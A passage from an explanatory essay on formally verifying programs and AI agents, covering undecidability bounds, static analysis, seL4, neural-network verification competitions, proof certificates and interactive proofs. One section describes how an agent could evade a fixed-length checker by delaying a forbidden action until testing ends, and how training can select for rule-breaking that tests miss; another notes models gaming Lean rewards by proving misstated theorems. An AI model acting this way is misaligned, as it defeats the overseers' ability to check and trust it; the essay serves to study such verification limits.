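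This is practical for tiny machines. Pérez-Acle worked out the exact verdict for all 2,744 three-state machines in a simple class, but with five states the class grows to 5,153,632 machines. A laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory has about 64 billion bits, so the number of its possible states has about 19 billion digits.

Melo and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend step limits that they consider tractable, such as 2⁸⁰ steps rather than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a computer that takes a billion steps a second would need about 38 million years to complete 2⁸⁰ steps.

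Perhaps a clever checker could read the code and answer sooner. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can do so and still be right about every program. The proof gives the program of the halting argument a deadline:

1. Choose a budget of T steps. Suppose that a checker D reads the text of any program together with the number T, and always determines correctly whether the program overspends within T steps.
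2. Write a program that runs D on the program's own text and on T. If D outputs "complies", the program immediately pays $600 to a stranger. If D outputs "overspends", the program stops without paying.
3. If D finishes early enough for the program to act within the budget, D is wrong either way.
4. D is never wrong, so it must still be running when the budget is nearly or wholly used up. The program has then paid nothing within T steps, and "complies" is the correct answer, however late it comes.

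Running D inside another program costs some extra time. If this multiplies the running time by at most a constant c, the argument gives

c × (t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀,

where t is the time that D takes on this program, ℓ is the length of D's input, and c₀ is the handful of steps that the program needs in order to act. The input is short, because writing down T takes few digits. A budget of 2⁸⁰ steps adds only 81 binary digits to the input, yet forces D to work for about 2⁸⁰/c steps. Each further digit doubles the work.

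The same reasoning underlies the time-hierarchy theorem, which says that computers can solve more problems when they have substantially more time. Pérez-Acle applies it to gatekeepers and concludes that, in the worst case, an always-correct check of a program's text is at most a constant factor faster than running the program in a sandbox for the whole budget. A check that is that much faster on every program must sometimes decline to answer or give a wrong answer.

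A similar argument sets a minimum on the memory a checker needs. Suppose that D uses s bits of memory and, for every program that uses at most m bits while running, correctly predicts whether the program will ever overspend. A program that runs D on its own code and then does the opposite of what D predicts needs s bits plus an extra amount that depends on the length of D's code. If that total were at most m bits, D would have to be right about this program, but it is wrong. So s must be greater than m minus the extra amount, which means that an always-correct checker needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks. Melo and colleagues argue informally that checking a finite computer takes a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it.

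Pérez-Acle also says that for a machine with m bits of memory, an always-correct checker may need on the order of 2ᵐ steps. His proof doesn't quite show this, because it covers programs that run for up to 2ᵐ steps, however much memory they use. The program that defeats the checker has to run the checker, which may take more than m bits. A proof for programs confined to m bits would settle P versus PSPACE, the open question of whether every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory can also be solved in a modest amount of time. Most researchers expect that the answer is no, which would mean that no checker can be both fast and correct on all memory-limited programs, but nobody has proved it.

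### Random programs and programs written against the check

The time-budget theorem guarantees that each fast checker misjudges at least one program. To demonstrate this, Pérez-Acle wrote eight checkers and, for each, a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. He tried each pair at eight budgets, from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the whole budget was right every time, taking T + 1 steps for a budget of T. It was also right in all 40 cases of a benign benchmark.

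The other seven checkers were wrong about their own opponents at every budget. One ran the program for half the budget, found no forbidden action and approved it, but the program performed the action at step T/2 + 3. Another searched the code for the forbidden instruction, and a third judged programs by their length. A checker that flipped a coin also failed every time, evidently because the experiments used fixed random seeds, which let the program reproduce the flip. If the program couldn't have predicted the flip, this checker would have been right about half the time.

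Programs that nobody designed to fool a checker were much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and tested them for between 4 and 4,096 steps. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and at every length the median unsafe program performed the forbidden action by step 6. Among unsafe programs of 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Across the entire sample, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

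These results partly support CSER's remark that making unpredictable programs takes deliberate effort. Pérez-Acle leaves out programs whose behaviour he couldn't settle, which probably include those that wait a very long time before acting, so short tests may miss more unsafe programs than the figures show. Late violations also became more common as programs grew. The step by which 99% of unsafe programs had acted rose from 3 for the shortest programs to 21 for the longest, which had only 24 instructions. The miss rates don't apply to trained agents, which are vastly larger and very unlike random strings of instructions.

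Longer tests didn't help with every rule. For his version of the secrecy rule, Pérez-Acle ran each program once with each value of the secret, stopped both runs after the same number of steps and compared what they had published. At every test length from 64 steps up, this test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. The 5,434 programs it wrongly rejected at 4,096 steps all publish the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds. One run is always ahead of the other, so the outputs never match when the test stops. The test made no mistakes on compliant programs when both runs had halted before the step limit.

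### Does it matter that there are infinitely many finite machines?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint by Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita that responds directly to Melo and colleagues, argues that being finite does not exempt AI systems from undecidability. It relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about *finite structures*. A finite structure is a finite set of objects and the relations between them, such as a group of computers and a record of which ones are connected. A logical sentence like "every computer is connected to at least two others" is true in some structures and false in others. We can check whether it is true in any one finite structure by going through the objects. Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can confirm every sentence that is true in all finite structures without also confirming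 at least one that isn't.

The proof again uses halting. For any computation C, we can write a sentence that describes a complete, halting run of C, including the contents of every memory cell at every step and the rules that lead from one step to the next. If C halts, the run is finite, so some finite structure makes the sentence true, but none does if C never halts. The sentence's negation is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when C never halts, and no procedure can confirm this for every non-halting C.

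Gumbau accepts that safety is decidable for any fixed finite structure. But he argues that an AI system needs a guarantee that covers all possible finite hardware configurations, because a system that modifies itself may end up in any of them, and that no algorithm can provide such a guarantee.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not apply to a given system on given hardware, because it requires finite structures with no limit on their size. If the assistant may run on any computer with up to a terabyte of memory, it has finitely many possible configurations, so the question is decidable, though hopelessly slow to answer by brute force. Even where the theorem applies, it only rules out a procedure that works for all sentences, and we may still be able to prove the one we care about. Agarwal gives the example of a sorting algorithm, which people trust because they can prove that it puts every list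 in order. One proof covers infinitely many lists, each of them finite.

Gumbau's chess example has the same weakness. He writes that finding an efficient supervising algorithm for chess on the ordinary 8 × 8 board is equivalent to settling whether P equals PSPACE. But that open problem concerns how the work grows as problems get larger, so it is about chess on boards of every size, and the ordinary board is a single finite problem. Chess on that board is hard because it has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions, and a result about all boards doesn't show whether someone could find a shortcut for this one.

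Gumbau's case is stronger for a system that keeps rewriting itself, since a proof about one version may not hold for the next. Applying Rice's theorem again, he shows that for some methods of self-modification, no procedure can determine for every program whether the next rewrite will make a safe program unsafe or an unsafe one safe. But his conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be given lasting certification doesn't follow. An assistant might keep rewriting how it composes email while every payment passes through a counter that it cannot alter. One proof about the counter would then show that the assistant will always keep the cap rule, even though its behaviour never settles. Developers can also prevent each rewrite from running until it has been checked, an option that Gumbau's paper allows for, though the wait may be long.

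### When the worst case matters

A trained AI system isn't a random program, but nobody wrote it to defeat a particular checker either. The worst case should worry a developer more if something pushes the system towards behaviour that the checker gets wrong.

Selection can favour unsafe programs that pass a test, even if nobody intends to deceive. At the rates that Pérez-Acle measured, about 16 of 1,000 random 24-instruction programs are unsafe, and an 8-step test misses about 5 of those. A program picked at random from those that pass has roughly a 1 in 200 chance of being unsafe. But suppose that the forbidden action earns money, and someone searches the passing programs for the highest earners. The search will find the 5 that the test missed. A developer who trains a model for results and penalises whatever a checker flags is running the same kind of search, if breaking the rule helps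 to get results.

A system may also be motivated to evade its checker, and it needs less to do so than the proofs might suggest. The program in the time-budget theorem contains a complete copy of its checker, but a program that waits until the test is over needs only one number. Pérez-Acle describes a program that counts down from d and performs the forbidden action at step 2d + 3, so it passes any test of fixed length if d is large enough. An agent could do the same if it knew roughly how long tests last or could recognise that a test is over.

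A payroll program written by an honest engineer may well have bugs, but it was neither selected nor designed to evade a checker, so undecidability gives little reason to distrust a good test of it. If a developer has grounds to think that training has favoured whatever evades the checker, or that the target is trying to evade it, the checker's good record on ordinary programs is weak evidence that it will work on the target. The developer then needs a check that stays sound even for the worst program, such as one that rejects whatever it can't prove safe.

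## What can be proved about one particular program or neural network?

A verifier can be useful even though none can judge every program. It approves only programs it can prove safe, and it rejects the rest or declines to answer. Engineers routinely use such verifiers on ordinary software. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) describes the fifteenth round of an annual contest between automatic tools that check programs in languages such as C and Java. A verifier's usefulness depends on what its proofs assume and on how many good programs it fails to approve.

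### Proving "never" in a finite time

*Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, replaces the exact values in a program with descriptions that cover many values at once, such as "between 0 and 500". An analyser runs the program on these descriptions and widens them whenever it has to approximate, so they always cover everything the program can do. If the descriptions include no violation, the program has none.

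Take the counter that enforces the cap rule. It keeps the day's total, which starts at 0. For each requested payment it computes new = total + amount, pays only if new is at most 500, and then sets the total to new. An analyser that tracks ranges can reason as follows:

1. Before the first request, the total lies in [0, 0].
2. The amount can be any number from 0 up, so new can be too. But the program pays only if new is at most 500, so after one request the total lies in [0, 500].
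3. If the total lies in [0, 500] before a request, it also lies in [0, 500] afterwards. The range has stopped changing, so no number of further requests can take the total outside it.

Two passes through the loop are enough to prove a statement about runs of any length, which watching the program run could never prove. In some other loops, the range never settles. For example, if a variable goes up by one on each pass, its range grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1] to [0, 2] and so on. The analyser then widens the range to "any number from 0 up", which lets it finish but makes the result less precise.

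The proof above assumes ordinary arithmetic. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, where a sum above 2,147,483,647 wraps to a negative number. If the total is 300 and someone requests $2,147,483,647, `new` becomes negative and passes the test, and the assistant pays. A sound analyser for real code has to allow for wrapping, so it rejects this counter until the programmer adds a check that the requested amount is at most 500.

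Sound analysers also reject some safe programs. Suppose an assistant reads a whole number n from each email and pays $600 only if n² leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. It never pays, because the square of an even number leaves 0 and the square of an odd number leaves 1. An analyser that tracks only ranges finds that the remainder lies between 0 and 3, can't exclude 3, and rejects the assistant. An analyser that also tracks remainders after division by 4 can approve it. But by Rice's theorem, any analyser improved in this way will still fail to approve some other safe program.

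The method works on large programs. In 2003 the analyser Astrée automatically proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, which is 132,000 lines of C, has no run-time errors such as division by zero or reading past the end of an array. The proof does not cover whether the software flies the aircraft well.

### The verifier in the Linux kernel

Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel (the core of the operating system), for example to filter network traffic. A faulty one could crash the machine or expose its memory, so the kernel first runs a verifier on each program. The verifier follows the possible paths through the program and records whether each stored value is a number or a memory address and what range it can lie in. It rejects the program if it can't show that every memory access stays within bounds. It also rejects any program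 it can't finish analysing within a million instructions, so it never has to solve the halting problem.

Some safe programs also fail this check. Programmers usually respond by adding a redundant test, such as "stop if the index exceeds 63", which gives the verifier the range it needs. Incompleteness is tolerable here because programmers want their programs approved and can change them.

The guarantee depends on the verifier's own code, which can have bugs even when the method is sound. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul showed that the verifier miscalculated ranges after some 32-bit operations, so a program could pass the check and then read and write kernel memory it should not have been able to reach.

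### An operating-system kernel with a full proof

A much stronger result exists for seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (*seL4*, 2009) proved that the C code does only what an abstract specification of the kernel allows, and a program checked every step of the proof. It follows that the kernel never crashes and no application can make it overrun a buffer. The work uncovered 144 bugs in the C code and took about 20 person-years, including developing the tools. The team designed the kernel from the start so that it could be verified.

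Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly code were correct. Later work proved that the compiled machine code matches the C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler. Another later proof shows that the kernel, suitably configured, stops information from passing between applications that should be separate. That proof does not cover timing, so an application that can measure delays might still learn a secret, just as an outsider with an exact clock could learn one from the assistant.

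### Which programs must the gatekeeper admit?

A gatekeeper that rejects everything is sound, so soundness alone doesn't make one usable. Pérez-Acle adds a second requirement. Let P be the set of permitted programs, O the programs in P that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and A the programs it actually admits. It needs

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

which means that it admits everything it must and nothing forbidden. It may treat the remaining permitted programs either way. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set A fits between O and P. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting forever, a confirmable set is enough. The proof is short, because a working gatekeeper is itself a procedure that decides or confirms its own A, and anyone who has such a procedure can use it as a gatekeeper.

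If O includes all of P, then A must equal P, and the gatekeeper again faces the impossible task. Pérez-Acle credits Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider with the result for this case. He adds the gap between what a gatekeeper may admit and what it must admit. Suppose a company promises to admit every assistant that sends all payments through its standard counter, in a fixed form that a program can recognise from the code. The company can keep that promise without ever admitting an assistant that breaks the cap rule. A developer whose harmless assistant lacks the counter can add one.

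The promise must be about programs that the gatekeeper can recognise. Pérez-Acle points out that a procedure may generate a set of programs even though no procedure can decide whether a given program is in that set. So if AI systems are built from proven parts, as Melo and colleagues propose, the finished system must either show in its code how it was built or come with a record of its construction.

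Pérez-Acle also measured how much sound methods miss. On all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple language, his methods certified 98.2% for the rule against a forbidden action. For his secrecy rule, they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose status he could establish. They made no mistakes on either rule. Cruder lists admitted a smaller share of compliant machines as the machines grew. A list of machines without the forbidden instruction admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. For secrecy, a list of machines that never publish anything admitted 35.3% of the compliant machines with three states and 10.9% of those with five. These machines are finite and small enough to classify exactly, so the losses come from the crude lists and not from undecidability.

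### What a proof about a neural network covers

The property to be proved about a neural network usually has the form "for every input in a region X, the output lies in a set Y". X is often a box, which gives each input number a lower and an upper limit. For an image classifier, X might contain every picture that differs from a certain photograph of a cat by at most 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel value, and Y might contain every output in which "cat" has the highest score.

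Another standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. One property is that the network never advises that the way is clear when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed.

A proof of either property covers more inputs than anyone could test. But the cat property concerns only the neighbourhood of one photograph, so proving it guarantees nothing about the next photograph. The ACAS Xu property covers a whole class of situations, which makes it closer to a safety rule. People can state it because each input has a known physical meaning.

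### Why exact answers can be slow

Many networks are built mainly from *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units have positive inputs, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can check the property quickly. Melo and colleagues suggest checking each region where the network is linear instead of trying every input. This helps, but a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ such regions, one for each combination of units with positive inputs.

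In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that checking such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check, but a method that found violations quickly in every network would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of these is to find out whether a logical formula can be made true, and a network can encode it:

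1. Let each input x stand for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. For a clause such as "a or b or not c", compute s = a + b + (1 − c). If the clause is true, s is at least 1, so ReLU(1 − s) is 0. If the clause is false, s is 0 and ReLU(1 − s) is 1.
3. Let the first output be 1 minus the sum of these ReLU terms. For inputs of 0 and 1, it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
4. To rule out inputs such as 0.5, let the second output be the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the inputs. It is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

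The property "no input in the box makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0" holds exactly when no assignment of values to the variables makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast on all networks could therefore also quickly determine whether any given formula can be made true.

This is again a worst-case result. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers that began in 2020, includes a benchmark of 100 networks built in this way from random formulas with up to 100 variables each. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three verifiers got all 100 right.

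### Bounding and splitting

Most tools compute bounds that are guaranteed to contain the output but may be too wide. For example, a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden units h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x), and output y = h₁ − h₂ always outputs 0. Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 0.5.

With interval bounds, h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 1]. The largest difference these intervals allow is 1 − 0 and the smallest is 0 − 1, so y lies in [−1, 1]. This bound is true but too weak, because the method does not track that h₁ and h₂ are always equal and so allows for the impossible case in which one is 1 and the other 0.

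We can split the input range at 0.5 and treat each half separately:

- If x lies in [0, 0.5], both hidden units lie in [0, 0.5], so y lies in [−0.5, 0.5].
- If x lies in [0.5, 1], both hidden units lie in [0.5, 1], so y again lies in [−0.5, 0.5].

Every input is in one of the halves, so y ≤ 0.5 holds for all inputs. In this method, *branch and bound*, the verifier computes bounds, splits any piece where they are too weak, and repeats until it has proved every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time.

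Splitting the input takes more computation as the required bound gets tighter and the number of inputs grows. A piece of width w gives the bound y ≤ w, so proving y ≤ 0.01 takes 100 pieces, and no finite number of pieces proves y ≤ 0. If each of 10 inputs needs 100 pieces, there are 100¹⁰ boxes to check.

Better tools replace fixed limits with linear formulas that keep track of where a value comes from. When x is never negative, ReLU(x) is simply x, so such a tool computes y = x − x = 0 without splitting. If x can lie anywhere in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) is no longer a straight line, but it lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. Applying the upper line to h₁ and the lower line to h₂ gives

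y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx.

With α = 0 this proves only that y ≤ 1, but with α = ½ it proves that y ≤ ½. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, adjusts such slopes automatically to get the tightest bound. It can prove stronger results by treating positive and negative inputs to a hidden unit as separate cases. Here, both units equal x if x ≥ 0 and both equal 0 if x ≤ 0, so the two cases together prove that y is exactly 0. In a large network, each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so the computing time can again grow exponentially.

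### How large a network can tools verify?

Seven tools finished the 2025 competition. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. On the main benchmarks, α,β-CROWN proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to 1,082 others. Its results on six sets of networks show that size alone doesn't determine how hard the task is:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
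|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | Safety conditions hold throughout a bounded range of states | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Variations of a sentence keep its class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable in given situations | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives small changes to every pixel | 125 of 200 |
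| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small changes to the image | 129 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

Neural network verification has progressed since the original tests on ACAS Xu, in which some properties took days to check and some checks never finished. By 2025, three tools could complete all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds per check, though on newer hardware. α,β-CROWN proved 17 properties of VGGNet-16, the largest network in the competition, and refuted one.

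The vision transformers are more relevant to language models because they have the same basic design. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the benchmark's creators deliberately made these networks shallow and narrow, with two or three layers. The networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Even at this small size, the winning tool left 75 of the 200 properties unresolved, though the creators had removed the easiest ones.

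The competition also shows that a reported proof can be wrong. One benchmark consisted of 50 false properties whose counterexamples were hard to find. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found a counterexample to each. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. SobolBox samples inputs and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Under one of the two scoring methods, 437 of its results were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Its makers acknowledge that this kind of testing is unsound.

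The two scoring methods exist because computers round numbers. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. When they ignored differences of up to one millionth, 19 of the 190 proofs that the tool NNV claimed on CIFAR-100 turned out to be wrong. They hope future competitions will require proofs that a separate program can check.

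*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports results from the next round. For several properties of vision transformers, one tool claimed a proof in about a second, and no time is listed for the others. If these proofs are correct, they are a large advance. But the benchmark's creators had removed most properties with known counterexamples, so it is a poor test for false proofs.

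Frontier language models are far larger than any of these networks. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish the models' sizes, but Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer. These properties also concern a single pass through a network, while an agent runs its model thousands of times in a loop with tools.

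### Nobody has a formula for "deceives the user"

Even with faster tools, we would still need a specification. The cap rule is easy to state as a formula because it mentions only payments and dates. To prove instead that the assistant never deceives its user, we would need to describe a set Y of honest outputs. But whether "Your meeting is on Tuesday" is deceptive depends on when the meeting is, what the assistant has worked out about it, and what the user will conclude. A formula about the network's inputs and outputs has no terms for these things.

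*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) formally defines deception as, roughly, intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver doesn't believe. To apply this definition to a language model, a verifier would need a reliable way to identify the model's beliefs and intentions in its weights and activations, and no such method exists.

The sentence classifiers in the 2025 competition show how much of even a simpler concept is lost when it is turned into something a verifier can check. One classifier recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, since a chatbot may be legally required to tell them. The benchmark's creators generated variations of a sentence with the same meaning and used a separate language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all these lists, and the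 verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

The proof doesn't cover paraphrases that fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the much larger model that converts sentences into numbers. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these properties of boxes, but that doesn't show how well the boxes capture meaning.

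Another option is to have a second network score each answer for honesty and to prove that the assistant's answers always score highly. This property can be written as a formula, but if the scoring network gives high scores to some dishonest answers, the assistant could give those answers and the proof would still hold. Melo and colleagues assume that a function for judging outputs already exists, and acknowledge that defining it would be the main practical difficulty. Dantas and colleagues found no approach to verifying language-model agents that is sound, complete and scalable, captures the intended meaning, and leaves the agent useful.

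### Guaranteed safe AI

Despite these obstacles, some researchers want to base AI safety on proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. The proof may be probabilistic, showing for example that the chance of a certain harm is below one in a million. Such a proof goes well beyond the competition properties because it covers the consequences of outputs as well as the outputs themselves.

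The approach depends heavily on the world model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues try to avoid relying on a single model. They keep many hypotheses about the world, weight them by the evidence, and estimate the risk of an action from hypotheses that are plausible and pessimistic. An agent could then refuse any action whose estimated risk is too high. Their bounds assume that the true hypothesis is among those considered. For realistic problems, the weights would also have to be approximated, which weakens the guarantee.

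Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to models of the physical world, not to the world itself. For the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, he argues that nobody can model the relevant biology and human behaviour accurately enough, or measure the starting conditions well enough, for a proof to give strong assurance. He also doubts that AI will solve this problem soon, because the obstacle is often a lack of data about the world rather than a lack of skill at proving theorems.

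The objection is much weaker for rules about software. To prove the cap rule, the world model only has to describe the payment tool and a clock, and seL4 shows that people can verify programs of that kind thoroughly. The objection is strongest for a rule such as "the assistant never helps a fraudster", because proving it requires a model of what strangers intend.

Supporters of the programme can reply that a world model needn't be accurate as long as it errs on the side of caution, much as an analyser uses ranges that are too wide. The disagreement is then about whether a model cautious enough to be true is still precise enough to permit useful actions. For example, if the model treats any payee as a possible fraudster, a verifier that relied on it would have to block the user's rent payment.

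## Can the system being checked supply evidence that is easy to verify?

A verifier that works alone has to find a proof before it can check one, and finding it usually takes more computation than checking it. An assistant or its developer can instead find the proof and supply it as a certificate. The verifier doesn't have to trust whoever produced the certificate, because a sound check rejects every certificate for a false claim. A small, simple program can therefore sometimes verify claims about a far more capable system.

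### Checking a product without multiplying

Suppose a server receives two n × n tables of numbers (matrices), A and B, and returns a table C that it claims is their product. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. The fastest known methods need on the order of n to the power 2.37, and only for enormous tables. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that avoids recomputing the product:

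1. Toss a coin for each column to get a list r of n zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result. Separately, multiply C by r.
3. If the two answers differ, reject C. If they agree, repeat with new coins, and accept C after 20 rounds without a difference.

Multiplying a table by a list takes n² multiplications, and each round does this three times, so a round takes about 3n². For n = 10,000, 20 rounds of the test take 6 billion multiplications, about 170 times fewer than the trillion the schoolbook method takes.

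A correct C always passes, while a wrong C fails each round with probability at least one half. To see why, suppose C has an error in row i and column j, and toss the coin for column j last. That coin determines whether the error counts towards the difference between the two answers in row i. The difference therefore has one value for heads and another for tails, and at most one of these can be zero. A wrong C passes all 20 rounds with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

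For example, suppose the rows of A are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the rows of B are (5, 6) and (7, 8). The bottom right entry of the product is 50, but the server returns 51. With r = (0, 1), the two answers are (22, 50) and (22, 51), which exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), both answers are (19, 43), so the error goes undetected in that round.

This error probability is a much stronger guarantee than a monitor's miss rate because it depends only on the verifier's coins. It therefore holds for every wrong C, including one that an adversary chose with full knowledge of the test. The server must not be able to predict the coins, because anyone who knows r can construct a wrong C that passes. The coins only reduce the computation needed to answer a question that is already decidable, and as we saw earlier, they can't help a verifier settle an undecidable one.

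Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so people have looked for similar ways to check that a server ran the claimed model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) requires the server to account for its *trace*, the list of all the activations it computed while producing its output. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) distinguishes this kind of "proof of inference" from a proof that the output is correct. For example, if a model is prone to paying fraudsters, a perfect proof of inference confirms that this model chose a payment, but not that the payment was legitimate.

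### Programs that arrive with a proof

George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same division of labour to software in 1996, calling it *proof-carrying code*. Whoever will run a program publishes a safety rule. The program's author sends the code with a formal proof that it obeys the rule. A checker on the receiving machine checks the proof and, if every step is valid, lets the program run without further supervision.

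The certificate for the counter that enforces the cap rule could state that the daily total stays between 0 and 500, a range that an analyser would otherwise have to find. The checker then only has to confirm that the total starts in this range and that no request can take it outside. An analyser without this help may fail to find the range, as the Linux kernel's verifier sometimes does.

The receiver doesn't have to trust the program's author. If someone alters the code on the way, the proof still fits only if the altered program also obeys the rule. The theorems about rulebooks apply to certificates too, since every sound system of certificates leaves out some safe programs. But certificates shift the search for a proof to the person who wants the program approved, who knows why it works and can rewrite it to make the proof easier. Pérez-Acle requires only that the check always finishes,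 so in theory a certificate could be astronomically long. In practice, a receiver also has to demand certificates short enough to read.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. Much of the software around it helps users find proofs, but a small program called the kernel rechecks each finished proof against a few basic rules of logic. If the kernel is correct, errors in the rest of the software can't make a false theorem pass. The check is the same whether the proof came from a mathematician, a language model or a random search.

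This makes Lean well suited to AI systems that produce mathematics faster than people can read it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's report *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Mathematicians have to read those arguments line by line, but when a result has a Lean proof, they can concentrate on what the theorem says.

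The formal statement still needs care, because Lean can't check whether it is the one its writer intended. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose a developer uses natural numbers to define the assistant's remaining budget as $500 minus the day's spending, and asks a model to prove that the budget never falls below zero. Lean will accept a proof. But the theorem is also true of an assistant that has spent $600, because 500 − 600 counts as 0.

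A proof can also depend on extra assumptions, since Lean allows users to add axioms or use a placeholder for a missing step. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, but a reader has to check the list. These loopholes matter more when training rewards a model for every proof that Lean accepts, because proving an easy misstatement of a theorem then earns the same reward as proving the real one. It is therefore safer if the model that writes the proof doesn't also write the statement.

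In mathematics, the statement of a theorem is often a few lines long and its proof a hundred pages, so checking only the statement by eye saves a lot of work. The saving is smaller for software. A full specification of an operating-system kernel is a long document, and an intended rule such as "never deceive the user" has no agreed formal statement.

### Asking questions instead of reading a proof

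A verifier can sometimes learn more by questioning the prover than by reading any fixed certificate. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced this idea in 1985 as the *interactive proof*. An efficient verifier exchanges messages with a *prover* that has unlimited computing power and that the verifier doesn't trust. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, state the two requirements as follows:

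- Completeness: some honest prover can convince the verifier of every true claim.
- Soundness: no prover whatsoever can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with a small probability that the designer fixes in advance.

"Efficient" here means in *polynomial time*, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Fixed certificates that a verifier can check in polynomial time are enough for the class of problems called NP. Adi Shamir proved that interaction is enough for all of PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe it is far larger. It includes the problem of determining which player wins a board game with a limited number of moves if both play perfectly. Shamir's theorem is usually written IP = PSPACE,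 where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs.

The main tool behind the theorem is the *sum-check protocol*. Suppose we want to count the settings of 50 switches that satisfy some condition. There are about 10¹⁵ settings, too many for the verifier to try. We can treat each switch as a variable that is 0 or 1 and translate the condition into a polynomial, writing "a and b" as a × b and "not a" as 1 − a. The polynomial equals 1 for each setting that satisfies the condition and 0 for every other. The count is therefore the sum of the polynomial over all settings, and the prover must justify the value it claims for this sum.

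A polynomial with two variables shows how the protocol works. Let g(x, y) = 2x + xy + y. When x and y are each set to 0 or 1, the four values of g are 0, 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7. A dishonest prover claims that the sum is 8.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The true formula is 5x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 7. The prover needs values that add up to 8, so it sends 6x + 1.
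2. The verifier confirms that 1 + 7 = 8 and then picks a random number for x, say 10. The prover's formula gives 61, which commits the prover to the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 61. The true sum is 51.
3. The verifier asks for g(10, y) as a formula in y. The true formula is 11y + 20. To reach 61, the prover sends 21y + 20.
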